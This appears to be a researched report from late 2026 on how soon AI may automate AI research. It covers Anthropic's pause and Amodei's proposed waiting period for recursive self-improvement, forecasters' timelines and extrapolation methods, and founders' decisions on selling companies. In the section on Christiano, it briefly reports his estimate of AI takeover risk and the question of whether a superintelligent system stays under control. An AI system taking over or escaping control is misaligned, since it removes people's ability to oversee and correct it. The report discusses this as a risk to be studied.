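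Anthropic's delay is the longest. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced on 30 November that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident caused the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if its safety work isn't far enough along. Six weeks of work at the company's recent pace equals about three months at its earlier pace. But smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Keeping them there could slow the company for longer than the pause.

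Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also stopped releasing new leading models to the general public until it can better detect misuse. This delays customers' access and Anthropic's revenue, but the company's researchers can still use unreleased models. Public benchmarks would then show even less about how fast the company is progressing.

### From voluntary pauses to a speed limit

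In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for a slowdown. Anthropic took one step on its own, letting outside evaluators work inside the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Amodei also asked governments and industry in democracies to manage the pace of AI together, and the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as supporters of the call, and Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as opponents.

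Evaluators have since started work, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies aren't giving them the full access an employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets. Having evaluators there doesn't delay anything by itself. Google's recent releases also show little sign of a shared slowdown. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

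A pause at the leading company can delay a transition by no more than its lead over its closest rival. If that lead is a month, a six-week pause delays the transition by only a month, because the rival gets there first. According to WPXI, Amodei says the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than a year. He therefore asks in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for a law binding the whole American industry. He still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

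Amodei's proposal includes risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, but its speed limit is aimed most directly at recursive self-improvement. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new leading model for research on its successors, except for safety work. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) describes this wait as an experiment and reports that Amodei wants the law to start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

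OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, want the industry to cap how intelligent AI systems can become relative to people, and to raise the cap as safety improves. They suggest basing the cap partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has offered to publish its own progress on this measure, but the cap is still only a proposal.

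A waiting period would affect the transition more than the gap before it. While people still do much of the research, a company that has to wait 60 days to use a new model loses only the extra help that model would have given over the old one. After full automation, the wait would set a minimum time between generations. A company could use at most six new generations a year to build their successors with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait, even if its AI could otherwise produce one every week. The limit would work only if the law also covered large updates to existing models, since a company could otherwise keep improving an approved model without another wait.

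## How long do forecasters expect the gap to last?

Current forecasts for the automation of AI research, or of all desk work, range from 2027 to 2050. Most people who shortened their forecasts after METR's November report expect a gap of a few months to about three years. The most distant dates come from people surveyed before that report, although one researcher who spoke after it still expects full automation in about 2040.

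The AI Futures Project, which produced the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, responded to METR within five days in an update by Lifland and colleagues. Dwarkesh Patel explained his own change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Three days later, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he interviewed Christiano, who devised the economic test of takeoff speed and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) is a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks some of these people have gone too far.

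The slower forecasts come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), a survey of AI experts and people with excellent records of predicting world events, and from Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to make them.

| Forecaster, 2026 | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | Superhuman AI researcher | Medians from May to November 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
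| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz, 18 November | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
| Christiano to Patel, 16 November | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | Developers don't slow down |
| Patel, 13 November | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | A couple of years, possibly a couple of months | None stated |
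| Patel, 13 November | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | None stated |
| Metaculus, July | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | None stated |
| Metaculus, July | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | None stated |
| Erdil to Patel, 27 November | Intelligence explosion from software alone | 10–20% within three years | None stated |
| Erdil to Patel, 27 November | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated |
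| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring | AGI | Median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring | AGI | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

### From METR's report to a date in 2027

METR's central figures imply that AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is the overall doubling divided by the 1.2-fold increase that other causes alone would have produced. In *AI 2027*, AI doesn't speed up progress that much until about April 2027, so Lifland and colleagues conclude that Anthropic is five months ahead of the scenario.

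That lead depends on METR's uncertain estimate of the speed-up due to AI. At the low end of METR's range, about 1.2, Anthropic would probably be behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Other measures already show progress running behind it. In August, before METR's report, Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Naam's figures for real research at OpenAI are also far behind it.

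The November update uses several methods to get from 1.7 to a date. The simplest extends AI's recent improvement in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, in a straight line. It gives July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty in the inputs. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending what its staff say about their productivity gives mid-2028. A model by Tom Davidson gives some time in 2027, but only if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, which is the most disputed point.

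The group's full model simulates many possible futures. When the forecasters kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times in November 2026, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the median moved later, because this removed futures in which AI's contribution was growing fastest. The forecasters' own medians range from May to November 2027.

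These methods agree fairly well, but nearly all of them rely on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's past year was unusual, most of the dates would be too early. The forecasters published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, but doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

### What the same group expected in April and August

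The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months. Until November it focused on the Automated Coder, its milestone that covers only coding. The table gives each forecaster's median date for that milestone.

| Forecaster | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
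| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mostly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. This second change was a judgement about what the milestone requires, which measurements of time horizons could not have settled.

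By August the group had added two more methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The ranges were still very wide. Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030, with a 10% chance of an earlier date and 10% of a later one. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

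METR's report came less than three months later. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the fastest of the three, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. His median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher had been the end of 2028. To explain the mismatch between forecast and measurement, Lifland and colleagues look mainly for faults in their model, but they reach no firm conclusion. METR's range is wide enough that some of the mismatch could also come from METR's estimate being too high.

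The group has also moved its forecasts later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing the scenario, which was meant to show a fast future rather than the median one. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Kokotajlo's dates have gone from 2027 to later and back again within about two years. He told Patel in late November that full automation of AI research was only slightly more likely than not in 2027, and might come in 2028 or 2029.

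### Christiano, Patel and Mowshowitz

Christiano told Patel that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. He also put the risk of AI taking over within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%. These are separate forecasts, because a superintelligent system might remain under control.

He expects a sudden change mainly because of what happened in mathematics, where he believes AI produced more advances in October 2026 than people had made in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he thinks machine learning is similar enough for the same to happen. He grants that AI research is messier and needs more computing power for experiments, but AI companies are also putting far more money and effort into automating it.

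Christiano's numbers are his own judgement. In his Hinton Lectures, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he said that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events could give a probability of takeover. He called it something like a coin flip if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, but hoped the real figure was much lower because they wouldn't do so.

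Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. His new forecast gives two estimates for AI research, and Salvaggio's summary left out the longer one, a couple of years. Patel expects automated research to fit so much progress into one year that AI will match the best experts in every field soon afterwards.

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but objects to treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case. If nobody slowed development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028. He also thinks many people reacted strongly to METR because they had ignored what Anthropic and OpenAI had been telling them for months. In his earlier post on the METR report, he notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in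 2026.

These forecasts are not independent evidence, because most of them respond to the same METR report and many of the forecasters know each other. Outsiders can't see the report's most informative evidence. Mother Jones notes that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, who has made similar warnings. The magazine describes the view that disaster could come within months as an outlier even among people who work on AI safety, most of whom think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

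### The slower forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a demanding definition of AGI, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. The median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters assume it arrives before 2100, so the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

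The definition explains why the panel's dates are later than forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher, which only has to be good at one job. It doesn't explain why they differ from the AI Futures Project's forecast for automating white-collar work. AI that can automate all white-collar work would come close to meeting the panel's definition or exceed it, and Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

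Timing explains some of the remaining difference between the forecasts. The panel answered in April and May, and the Metaculus dates are from July, so neither reflects METR's report. The institute itself says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But Erdil spoke three weeks after the report, and his median for full automation is still 2040. He told Patel that he mainly disagrees with Christiano and Kokotajlo about whether better AI could keep improving itself on a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. He thinks the evidence that it could is too weak to justify a high probability.

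These views are easier to compare as hazard rates, meaning the probability that an event happens in the next year if it hasn't happened yet. Christiano's rate for superintelligence on the current path is about 33%. Erdil's 10–20% chance of a software-driven explosion over three years works out to about 3.5–7% a year. If those rates stayed constant, the chance that the event had happened would reach 50% after about 20 months for Christiano and after nine to twenty years for Erdil. A two-year plan could therefore run its full course under Christiano's forecast, but we couldn't be very confident that it would.

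### How far one extrapolation can move

The programmer-based method that the AI Futures Project added in August shows how sensitive these dates are. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The method tracks the speed-up minus 1, because a speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity has to grow from 1 to 19. Kokotajlo estimated that it doubled every 5 months. That growth takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which led to May 2028.

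The same calculation works for AI progress as a whole. Suppose AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast and the milestone is 10 times, when one year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. The part above 1 has to grow from 0.7 to 9:

number of doublings = log₂(9 / 0.7) ≈ 3.7

If it doubles every 3 months, this takes about 11 months and ends in October 2027. If it doubles every 5 months, this takes about 18 months and ends in May 2028. If it doubles every 8 months, this takes about 29 months and ends in April 2029. The next table also varies the starting point, using the speed-ups due to AI that follow from the two ends of METR's range.

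| Speed-up now | Doubles every 3 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 16 months | 27 months | 44 months |
| 1.7 | 11 months | 18 months | 29 months |
| 2.1 | 9 months | 15 months | 24 months |

The dates now run from August 2027 to July 2030, and all the entries in the table are plausible. Nobody has measured the doubling time well. A speed-up of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November would mean a doubling every 3.3 months and a tenfold speed-up in November 2027. If the speed-up in May was instead 1.4, the doubling time would be 7.4 months and the date would be February 2029. Staff surveys and benchmark scores are not precise enough to reliably tell 1.2 from 1.4.

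In a series of surveys, Anthropic's staff reported that their coding speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which means the gain above 1x doubled about every 2 months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this doubling time to about 3.5 months because one model in that period was unusually good. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. Using 3.5 months would have moved his date of May 2028 about half a year earlier.

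### Why some forecasts name an exact day

The milestone of 10 in the last calculation was also a choice. A hyperbola seems to avoid the need for one, because it supplies its own end date:

y = k / (T − t) + c

Here *y* is the quantity, *t* is time, and *T* is the date at which *y* becomes infinite. A computer tries different values of *T*, *k* and *c* and keeps the ones that fit best. With *c* set to zero, speed-ups of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November give a *T* of January 2028. Changing the May figure to 1.3 moves *T* to mid-2028. Each curve passes exactly through its two points, but a straight line would too, so the fit is no evidence that *y* will become infinite.

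Cam Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026) takes the method to a deliberately absurd conclusion, a countdown to a particular millisecond in 2034. Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI: scores on a knowledge test called MMLU, the amount of text a dollar buys, the time between major releases, the share of code written by GitHub's Copilot, and the number of papers on "emergent" behaviour in AI. A straight line fitted four of them at least as well. For those four, moving the date when the curve reaches infinity further into the future never made the fit worse, so the "best" date was the latest one in the range searched.

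Only the count of papers about emergence had its own best-fit date, so the countdown runs to the date when that count would become infinite. Pedersen concludes that human excitement is what is accelerating. The Copilot series had only two data points, so any of the hyperbolas could fit it perfectly.

After a reader found mistakes in three of the MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and ran the calculation again. The date stayed the same to the millisecond because the test scores had never affected it. A date can therefore look robust when most of the data behind it have no effect on it. Removing one series at a time reveals this problem, since the date jumps to the end of the search range when the papers are removed. The date is given to the millisecond only because a computer can calculate any number of digits, however rough the data are.

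### How earlier forecasts turned out

Over the 18 months to October 2026, most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with results and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Most panellists thought the longest 80% time horizon would reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that length in April. Todd himself had predicted a top score of 32% by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but the best score was 94% by September.

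The largest error was also in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Mathematicians could need years to confirm it, but Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of less famous open problems by October.

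Leaders of AI companies made the opposite mistake and expected progress too early, though not by much. Todd found that developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. *AI 2027* also predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred on most measures, at least until METR's report, but was still among the most accurate forecasts he checked.

This record is a reason to give the slow forecasts less weight, but it covers a short period and mostly concerns test scores. Todd thinks his own early forecasts were too low because he expected the faster progress that began in 2024 to fade, and it didn't. Extending the recent trend would have worked well over those 18 months, but would work badly after progress next speeds up or slows down. Forecasters were right to expect little effect on economic growth or employment by late 2026, and those matter more to most businesses than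 FrontierMath scores do.

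## How do founders and their investors read the gap?

Founders and investors rarely give a date for a sudden transition. In public they discuss when to sell, how many people to hire and what to build, and their advice conflicts. The investor Elad Gil thinks most AI founders should consider selling soon. Altman believes that the takeoff has begun and that a tiny company can now do work that used to need a large one. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital doubts that a takeoff is coming soon and expects patient builders to do well. Almost nobody in business has publicly argued both that self-improving AI will end the current pace and that other companies' behaviour shows how soon this will happen.

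### Selling while prices are high

Gil started two companies and sold one to Twitter. He now invests alone, with billions of dollars at his disposal, according to *The AI boom won't last, a top VC warns* (2026). In *Random thoughts while gazing at the misty AI Frontier* (April 2026), he advised founders of successful AI companies to take "a cold hard look at exiting in the next 12-18 months". He exempted a handful of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

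Gil's main precedent is the dot-com boom. He counts roughly 2,000 companies that went public between 1995 and 2001, of which only a dozen or two survived. He told the podcaster Tim Ferriss, in *Elad Gil, Consigliere to Empire Builders*, that most of Detroit's dozens of early car makers also failed. He expects most AI start-ups to fail when rivals undercut them, the large AI companies build their own versions, or the technology moves on. Fast-growing revenue doesn't reassure him, because a rising market makes many companies look unstoppable.

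A dozen or two out of 2,000 is a survival rate of about 1%. At those odds, turning down $50 million makes sense on average only if the company would be worth more than $5 billion if it survived. A founder who puts the odds at 10% needs it to be worth only $500 million. The 1% is probably too pessimistic for this purpose, because the survivors don't include companies that sold at a good price, such as Broadcast.com, which Gil cites as a well-timed sale.

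Gil also thinks the best time to sell is short. On his own podcast, he said that most companies spend about 12 months at their peak value, "and then it crashes out", according to TechCrunch's *The 12-month window*. He gave Ferriss a range of six to 12 months. His warning sign is slowing growth. If a company's monthly revenue growth falls from 20% to 15% and then to 10%, it's still growing quickly enough to interest a buyer, but the founder can already see the trend.

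That sign is useful when competition builds up over months. It would be much less useful in a sudden transition, when an AI company might release a model that replaced the product overnight. Growth could look healthy until the week of the release.

Gil thinks some founders should never sell. The tests he suggests for recognising them include whether the product gets much better for customers each time the underlying AI model improves, and how hard it would be for customers to remove the product from their daily work. He gives less weight to owning unusual data, which he thinks founders overrate.

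For everyone else, he sees plenty of possible buyers, including the largest technology companies, specialists such as Thomson Reuters for legal software, and direct competitors. A company worth $3 trillion can pay $30 billion by giving up 1% of its shares. Ferriss's show notes on tim.blog mention a bigger example, SpaceX's option to buy the AI coding company Cursor for $60 billion.

Gil is very optimistic about AI and says the present is probably a "golden era" of people working with it. AI now produces a lot of useful but sloppy work that people still have to clean up, and he thinks this makes work more productive and more fun. He grants that the period may end if AI takes over the interesting parts. He also expects AI to automate coding and AI research early. He thinks only a breakthrough that a single company keeps secret could bring a breakaway before 2028, despite scarce computing power.

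So far the leading companies' public models have stayed close together, as he predicted. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's newest model matched Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index in November 2026. The companies' unreleased models could be further apart.

Gil's period for selling, counted from April 2026, ends between April and October 2027. The AI Futures Project's median dates for a superhuman AI researcher range from May to November 2027. The two ranges almost coincide, but for unrelated reasons, so neither supports the other. A founder who followed Gil's advice would sell because of competitors, and would be out before the earliest breakaway Gil thinks likely.

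A founder who also believed in an early transition would have a stronger reason to sell. Suppose the company has a 10% chance of surviving ordinary competition, and each year there is a one-in-three chance of a transition that makes its product worthless. After two years its chance of survival is about 4.4%, so refusing the $50 million makes sense only if success would be worth more than $1.1 billion, instead of $500 million. A buyer with the same forecast would offer less, though, and a founder paid in the buyer's shares would still be betting on how AI turns out.

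Gil has money on both sides of such deals. He has backed OpenAI and has invested in or advised SpaceX. Both companies would benefit if more founders were willing to sell. He has also backed AI start-ups such as Harvey and Perplexity, whose owners want high prices. It's hard to say which way this biases his advice. He introduced the post as a set of random thoughts, "some of which are probably wrong".

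### Building during the takeoff

Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, opened its 2026 conference by saying, half in jest, that the singularity had started on 1 January. He interviewed Altman on stage on day 119 by that count, and Altman said it did feel like "we are somehow in the takeoff" (*Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison*, 2026). Altman said AI models had become much better around the turn of the year, especially at coding, and that each week now felt a little different from the last.

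Altman said again in July that "we are now in the singularity", when Morse (2026) interviewed him about how to start a company in *Sam Altman*, an episode of the podcast *Relentless*. He said he and his colleagues had discussed the idea over lunch ten years earlier without taking it very seriously. But he also described progress as an exponential curve with no single tipping point, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. Küstür (2026), in *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*, contrasts this with the sudden, uncontrolled break of science fiction. Altman's singularity is therefore compatible with a steady pace, so a founder can't infer from it that the gap has closed.

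He says people with good ideas no longer need a technical partner to build them. In September he told Axios (2026) that this was the revenge of the "idea guy", the would-be founder who used to pester programmers. He said a generation could now try out ideas faster than ever. In his conversation with Collison, he argued that understanding users now matters more to a founder's success than technical skill alone.

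It is unclear how much faster start-ups can now work. The VC Corner's *Sam Altman Says We're Already Living Inside the Singularity*, a newsletter's summary of the *Relentless* interview, gives three different comparisons. A two-week-old start-up does a year's worth of work, a ten-week-old start-up outdoes what took another company a decade, and a ten-week-old start-up outdoes a year-old company from 2015. These imply speed-ups of 26, 52 and about 5 times, which differ so widely that the comparisons are best read as enthusiasm.

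Collison had better evidence, because Stripe's data show new businesses reaching significant revenue far faster than before. This fits Gil's view as well as Altman's, since a rival may need only a few months to copy a company that took a few months to build. It will take years to find out how long the revenue lasts.

Altman's encouragement to founders has hardly changed as his predictions about timing have changed. In June 2025, in The Singju Post's *The Future of OpenAI, ChatGPT’s Origins, and Building AI Hardware*, he spoke of superintelligence "in 10 or 20 years" and said it was the best time in history to start a company. Founders can infer little from this advice about how long they have, because it applies equally well whether the transition is distant or already under way.

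His company's plans also extend further into the future than his language suggests. According to the summary published with the Collison transcript, OpenAI has signed 20-year agreements for power and land, has a clear idea of its products for two years, and wants to double its staff in five years. It would have little reason to want twice as many people if it expected AI to do all its work soon.

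Founders who build on OpenAI's models also worry that OpenAI will compete with them. Collison asked Altman about the view that AI companies will take over their customers' businesses. Altman replied that some of his rivals want to, but that OpenAI would rather be a utility that sells intelligence at a low margin. But earlier in the same conversation, he said he wanted OpenAI's Codex to handle "all the work you do in front of a computer". A start-up that sells software for office work should probably plan for competition from Codex despite Altman's reassurance.

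Altman has clear commercial interests. Start-ups buy OpenAI's models, and Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public when he made the July remark. Sceptics accused him of marketing. Traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year at only 11%, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*.

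Other technology leaders disagreed about the singularity too. According to Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity was in the "foothills" of the singularity, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed such talk as speculation. Both men's companies make money from AI, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain their disagreement.

### Patient building

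In December 2025, Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026* argued for patience. It predicted a year of delays to data centres and AGI, alongside a relentless rise in AI use. It said that hoping for a rapid takeoff to carry one to the finish line was "likely to disappoint", and that the next stage would take hard work, creativity and endurance.

Sequoia argues that large firms try to build their own AI tools, struggle, tire of it and then buy from start-ups. Those start-ups use AI agents for their own legal work, recruiting and sales, so the best bring in more than $1 million of revenue per employee. Their costs also fall as computing gets cheaper. On this account, a company can grow very fast for years without any acceleration in AI progress.

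Use of AI kept rising in 2026, as Sequoia predicted, but its prediction that AGI would arrive in the 2030s at the earliest now looks less certain. Sequoia based that date partly on how experts had sounded in interviews with Dwarkesh Patel, who now thinks that expert-level AI in every field could plausibly arrive in 2027. Customers' habits have changed more slowly than AI researchers' forecasts, which changed a lot within a year.

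Ryan Petersen, the founder of the logistics company Flexport, asked a large European logistics firm how it used AI. The firm said it couldn't because of German works councils, which he found odd because he hadn't asked about cutting jobs. Mowshowitz quotes him in *AI #193*, along with Dean Ball of OpenAI, who still occasionally meets one of America's hundred largest firms that doesn't use AI coding agents. Petersen wasn't recommending a strategy, but a start-up that sells to firms this slow to adopt AI needs enough money to wait for them.

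Customers' slowness to change also protects the companies that already serve them. Gil similarly says that adopting AI usually requires people to change how they work, and that products built into that work tend to last. This protection is weaker than it looks if AI research speeds up, because AI companies don't have to wait for their customers.

Sequoia also has an interest in founders being patient. A venture fund makes most of its money from a few enormous successes. If it owns stakes in 100 companies, 99 can fail as long as the other one grows enough. The fund therefore loses little when a founder turns down a decent offer, but the founder has only one company.

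### What this means for a company

Gil, Altman and Sequoia don't cover every decision a founder has to make, so some entries below are inferences from their reasoning.

| Decision | Sell while prices are high | The takeoff has begun | Patience pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Keep hiring while the product is selling well | A few people with good ideas, supported by many AI agents | People who can help customers change how they work |
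| Fundraising | Enough to reach a sale | Little, or mostly for computing power | Enough for several years |
| Product | Something a large buyer lacks | Something that improves with each new AI model | Something customers use every day and can't easily remove |
| Selling | By about October 2027, before growth slows | Only if a better model would replace the product | Turn down early offers |

Although Gil tells founders to sell, he thinks a five-person start-up with eager customers should still hire as usual, and he expects it to get more out of each person. He reports that the heads of several larger companies plan to hold staff numbers flat while revenue grows, and he expects this to spread over two to four years.

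The three columns differ least on product. Everyone would want the company that sells scheduling software to dentists to have a product that improves when AI models do, and that handles so much of a practice's daily business that a dentist wouldn't bother to replace it. If a dentist's own AI system could write a good substitute in an afternoon, Gil would probably advise selling, and Altman's argument would offer little comfort. Patience would help only if dentists took years to discover this.

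The columns differ most on selling, and founders who raise money now can unintentionally limit their ability to sell later. Investors who pay a very high price for shares usually want a higher one when the company is sold, and many can block a sale. A founder who is unsure how long the gap will last may do better to accept a lower valuation and keep the option to sell.

### Who makes the full argument?

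A founder could reason that the pace of AI progress is still manageable, that self-improving AI will end that, and that the deals and spending of better-informed companies show roughly how much time is left. It's hard to find a founder who has publicly combined these claims, though each is easy to find on its own.

Gil comes closest, in an April post that describes a pleasant present that may not last, a self-improvement loop that might lead to "liftoff", and a deadline for selling. But he doesn't derive the deadline from the loop. When he talks to Ferriss about enormous acquisitions, he explains them by the size of the buyers and doesn't treat them as a sign of how much time is left. A commenter on The VC Corner's article also comes close, and warns that a founder whose product a better model would replace is "renting a temporary gap".

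Altman gave a reason founders might look for clues in what AI companies do. He told Collison that OpenAI's staff used GPT-4 for about eight months before its release, when almost nobody outside knew how good it was. Founders who judge progress by public models could be that far behind. But a company buys things for many reasons, and its purchases may not reveal anything about timing.

Most founders seem to spend little time on the subject. After Altman's *Relentless* interview, This Week in Startups asked Grant Lee, who runs the presentation company Gamma, and Philip Johnston, whose company Starcloud puts AI chips in orbit, whether we are in the singularity. They discussed it for about seven minutes and spent much of the rest of the hour on prices, keeping a company lean and betting that computing power would stay scarce.

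### After METR's report

METR published its findings about Anthropic on 5 November 2026, and no founder is on record as having sold, hired or changed a product because of them in the following month. The reactions that Mowshowitz collected came mostly from people who study AI, such as Cotra and Todd. On 21 November, *Anthropic’s $81.3B IPO💰, Nvidia rejects Huang’s return🚪, OpenAI launches GPT-6.2🚀* (Dominguez and Tottman, 2026) offered its readers, many of them founders, advice that would have been useful in any year on winning a first 1,000 customers without a sales team.

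People also kept starting companies. In early December, Jeff Dean, until recently Google's chief scientist, announced that his new company Discovery Loop had raised $1.2 billion to speed up science with AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, citing the Financial Times, puts Discovery Loop's staff at 43, or about $28 million raised per employee. Around the same time, a start-up called Rival Security launched with $10 million and more than 100 AI agents. It charges customers only for results. Gil had predicted in April that AI companies would increasingly sell finished work instead of software.

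Neither launch shows what its founders think about the gap. Someone might start Discovery Loop whether they expected automated research within months or in a decade. A fundraising round that large was also probably under way before METR published.

Anthropic's founders, who had a better view of METR's evidence than any other founders, took their company public on 19 November. They may have thought the price was high, or they may have needed money for chips while progress was fast. The sale wasn't a response to the report, since Anthropic had been preparing it for months.

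Mowshowitz writes that people who say there is almost no time left would act differently if they fully believed it. This would suggest that few founders expect a transition within months, but it isn't obvious what a founder who did expect one should do. A founder who can't find a buyer may just carry on. Sales also take time to negotiate, so a founder who decided to sell on the day METR published might not have had a deal to announce before 2027.

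## Can mergers and acquisitions show how long the gap is?

Mergers and acquisitions can't show when a sudden transition would come, because people buy and sell companies for many unrelated reasons. They could still offer a hint, since founders and buyers risk their own money and some of them know more about AI than the public does. Their deals may reveal beliefs that they wouldn't state openly. So far, though, interest rates, competition for staff and one enormous company explain the 2026 figures at least as well as fear of a transition does.

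### How a short gap should affect deals

A founder who fears that their company will soon lose its value should accept an offer earlier. For example, a founder whose company sells scheduling software to dentists might get an offer of $50 million. If they expect the company to be worth $80 million in a year, they have a good reason to wait, but a much weaker one if dentists might by then be able to get the same software from an AI system for almost nothing.

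A buyer with the same fear should pay less for finished products. Suppose the dental software earns $10 million a year and the buyer wants a return of 25% a year. Ten years of those earnings are worth about $36 million today, but two years are worth only about $14 million. The buyer would still pay for things that AI can't produce on request, such as customers, records of real work and computing power. It's less clear how much the buyer should pay for skilled staff, because AI might replace them after a transition, but until then they could help a company reach it first.

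If founders and buyers become equally afraid, founders will ask for less and buyers will offer less. Prices will fall, but the number of sales may not change. A rise in sales suggests that founders have become more afraid than buyers, or that something else has made buyers more eager to buy.

### A rule for selling or waiting

A simple equation describes the founder's choice. It is only an illustration, and real founders also care about their staff, their taxes and whether they still enjoy the work. An owner is indifferent between selling now and waiting a year when

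(1 + g)(1 − hL) = 1 + d

Here *g* is how much the company's value will grow over the year if nothing goes badly wrong, *h* is the probability that something does, and *L* is the share of the value that this would destroy. The left side is the expected value in a year of each dollar the company is worth today. On the right, *d* is the return the owner requires for taking the risk. The owner should wait if the left side is larger and sell if the right side is larger.

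For the dental company, *g* is 60%. If *d* is 25%, then 1 − *hL* is 1.25/1.6, or about 0.78, so *hL* is about 0.22. If the bad event would destroy 90% of the company's value, *h* is about 24% a year. At that rate, the average wait for the event is about four years.

| Growth expected | Hazard rate if the loss is 50% | Hazard rate if the loss is 90% | Average wait if the loss is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
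| 30% | 8% | 4% | 23 years |
| 60% | 44% | 24% | 4 years |
| 100% | 75% | 42% | 2.4 years |

Someone who sees only the sale can't tell which row applies. A founder whose company's growth has slowed to 30% should sell if the annual risk of ruin is 4%, a risk almost any start-up runs. So Gil's advice to sell when growth slows makes sense even without a transition.

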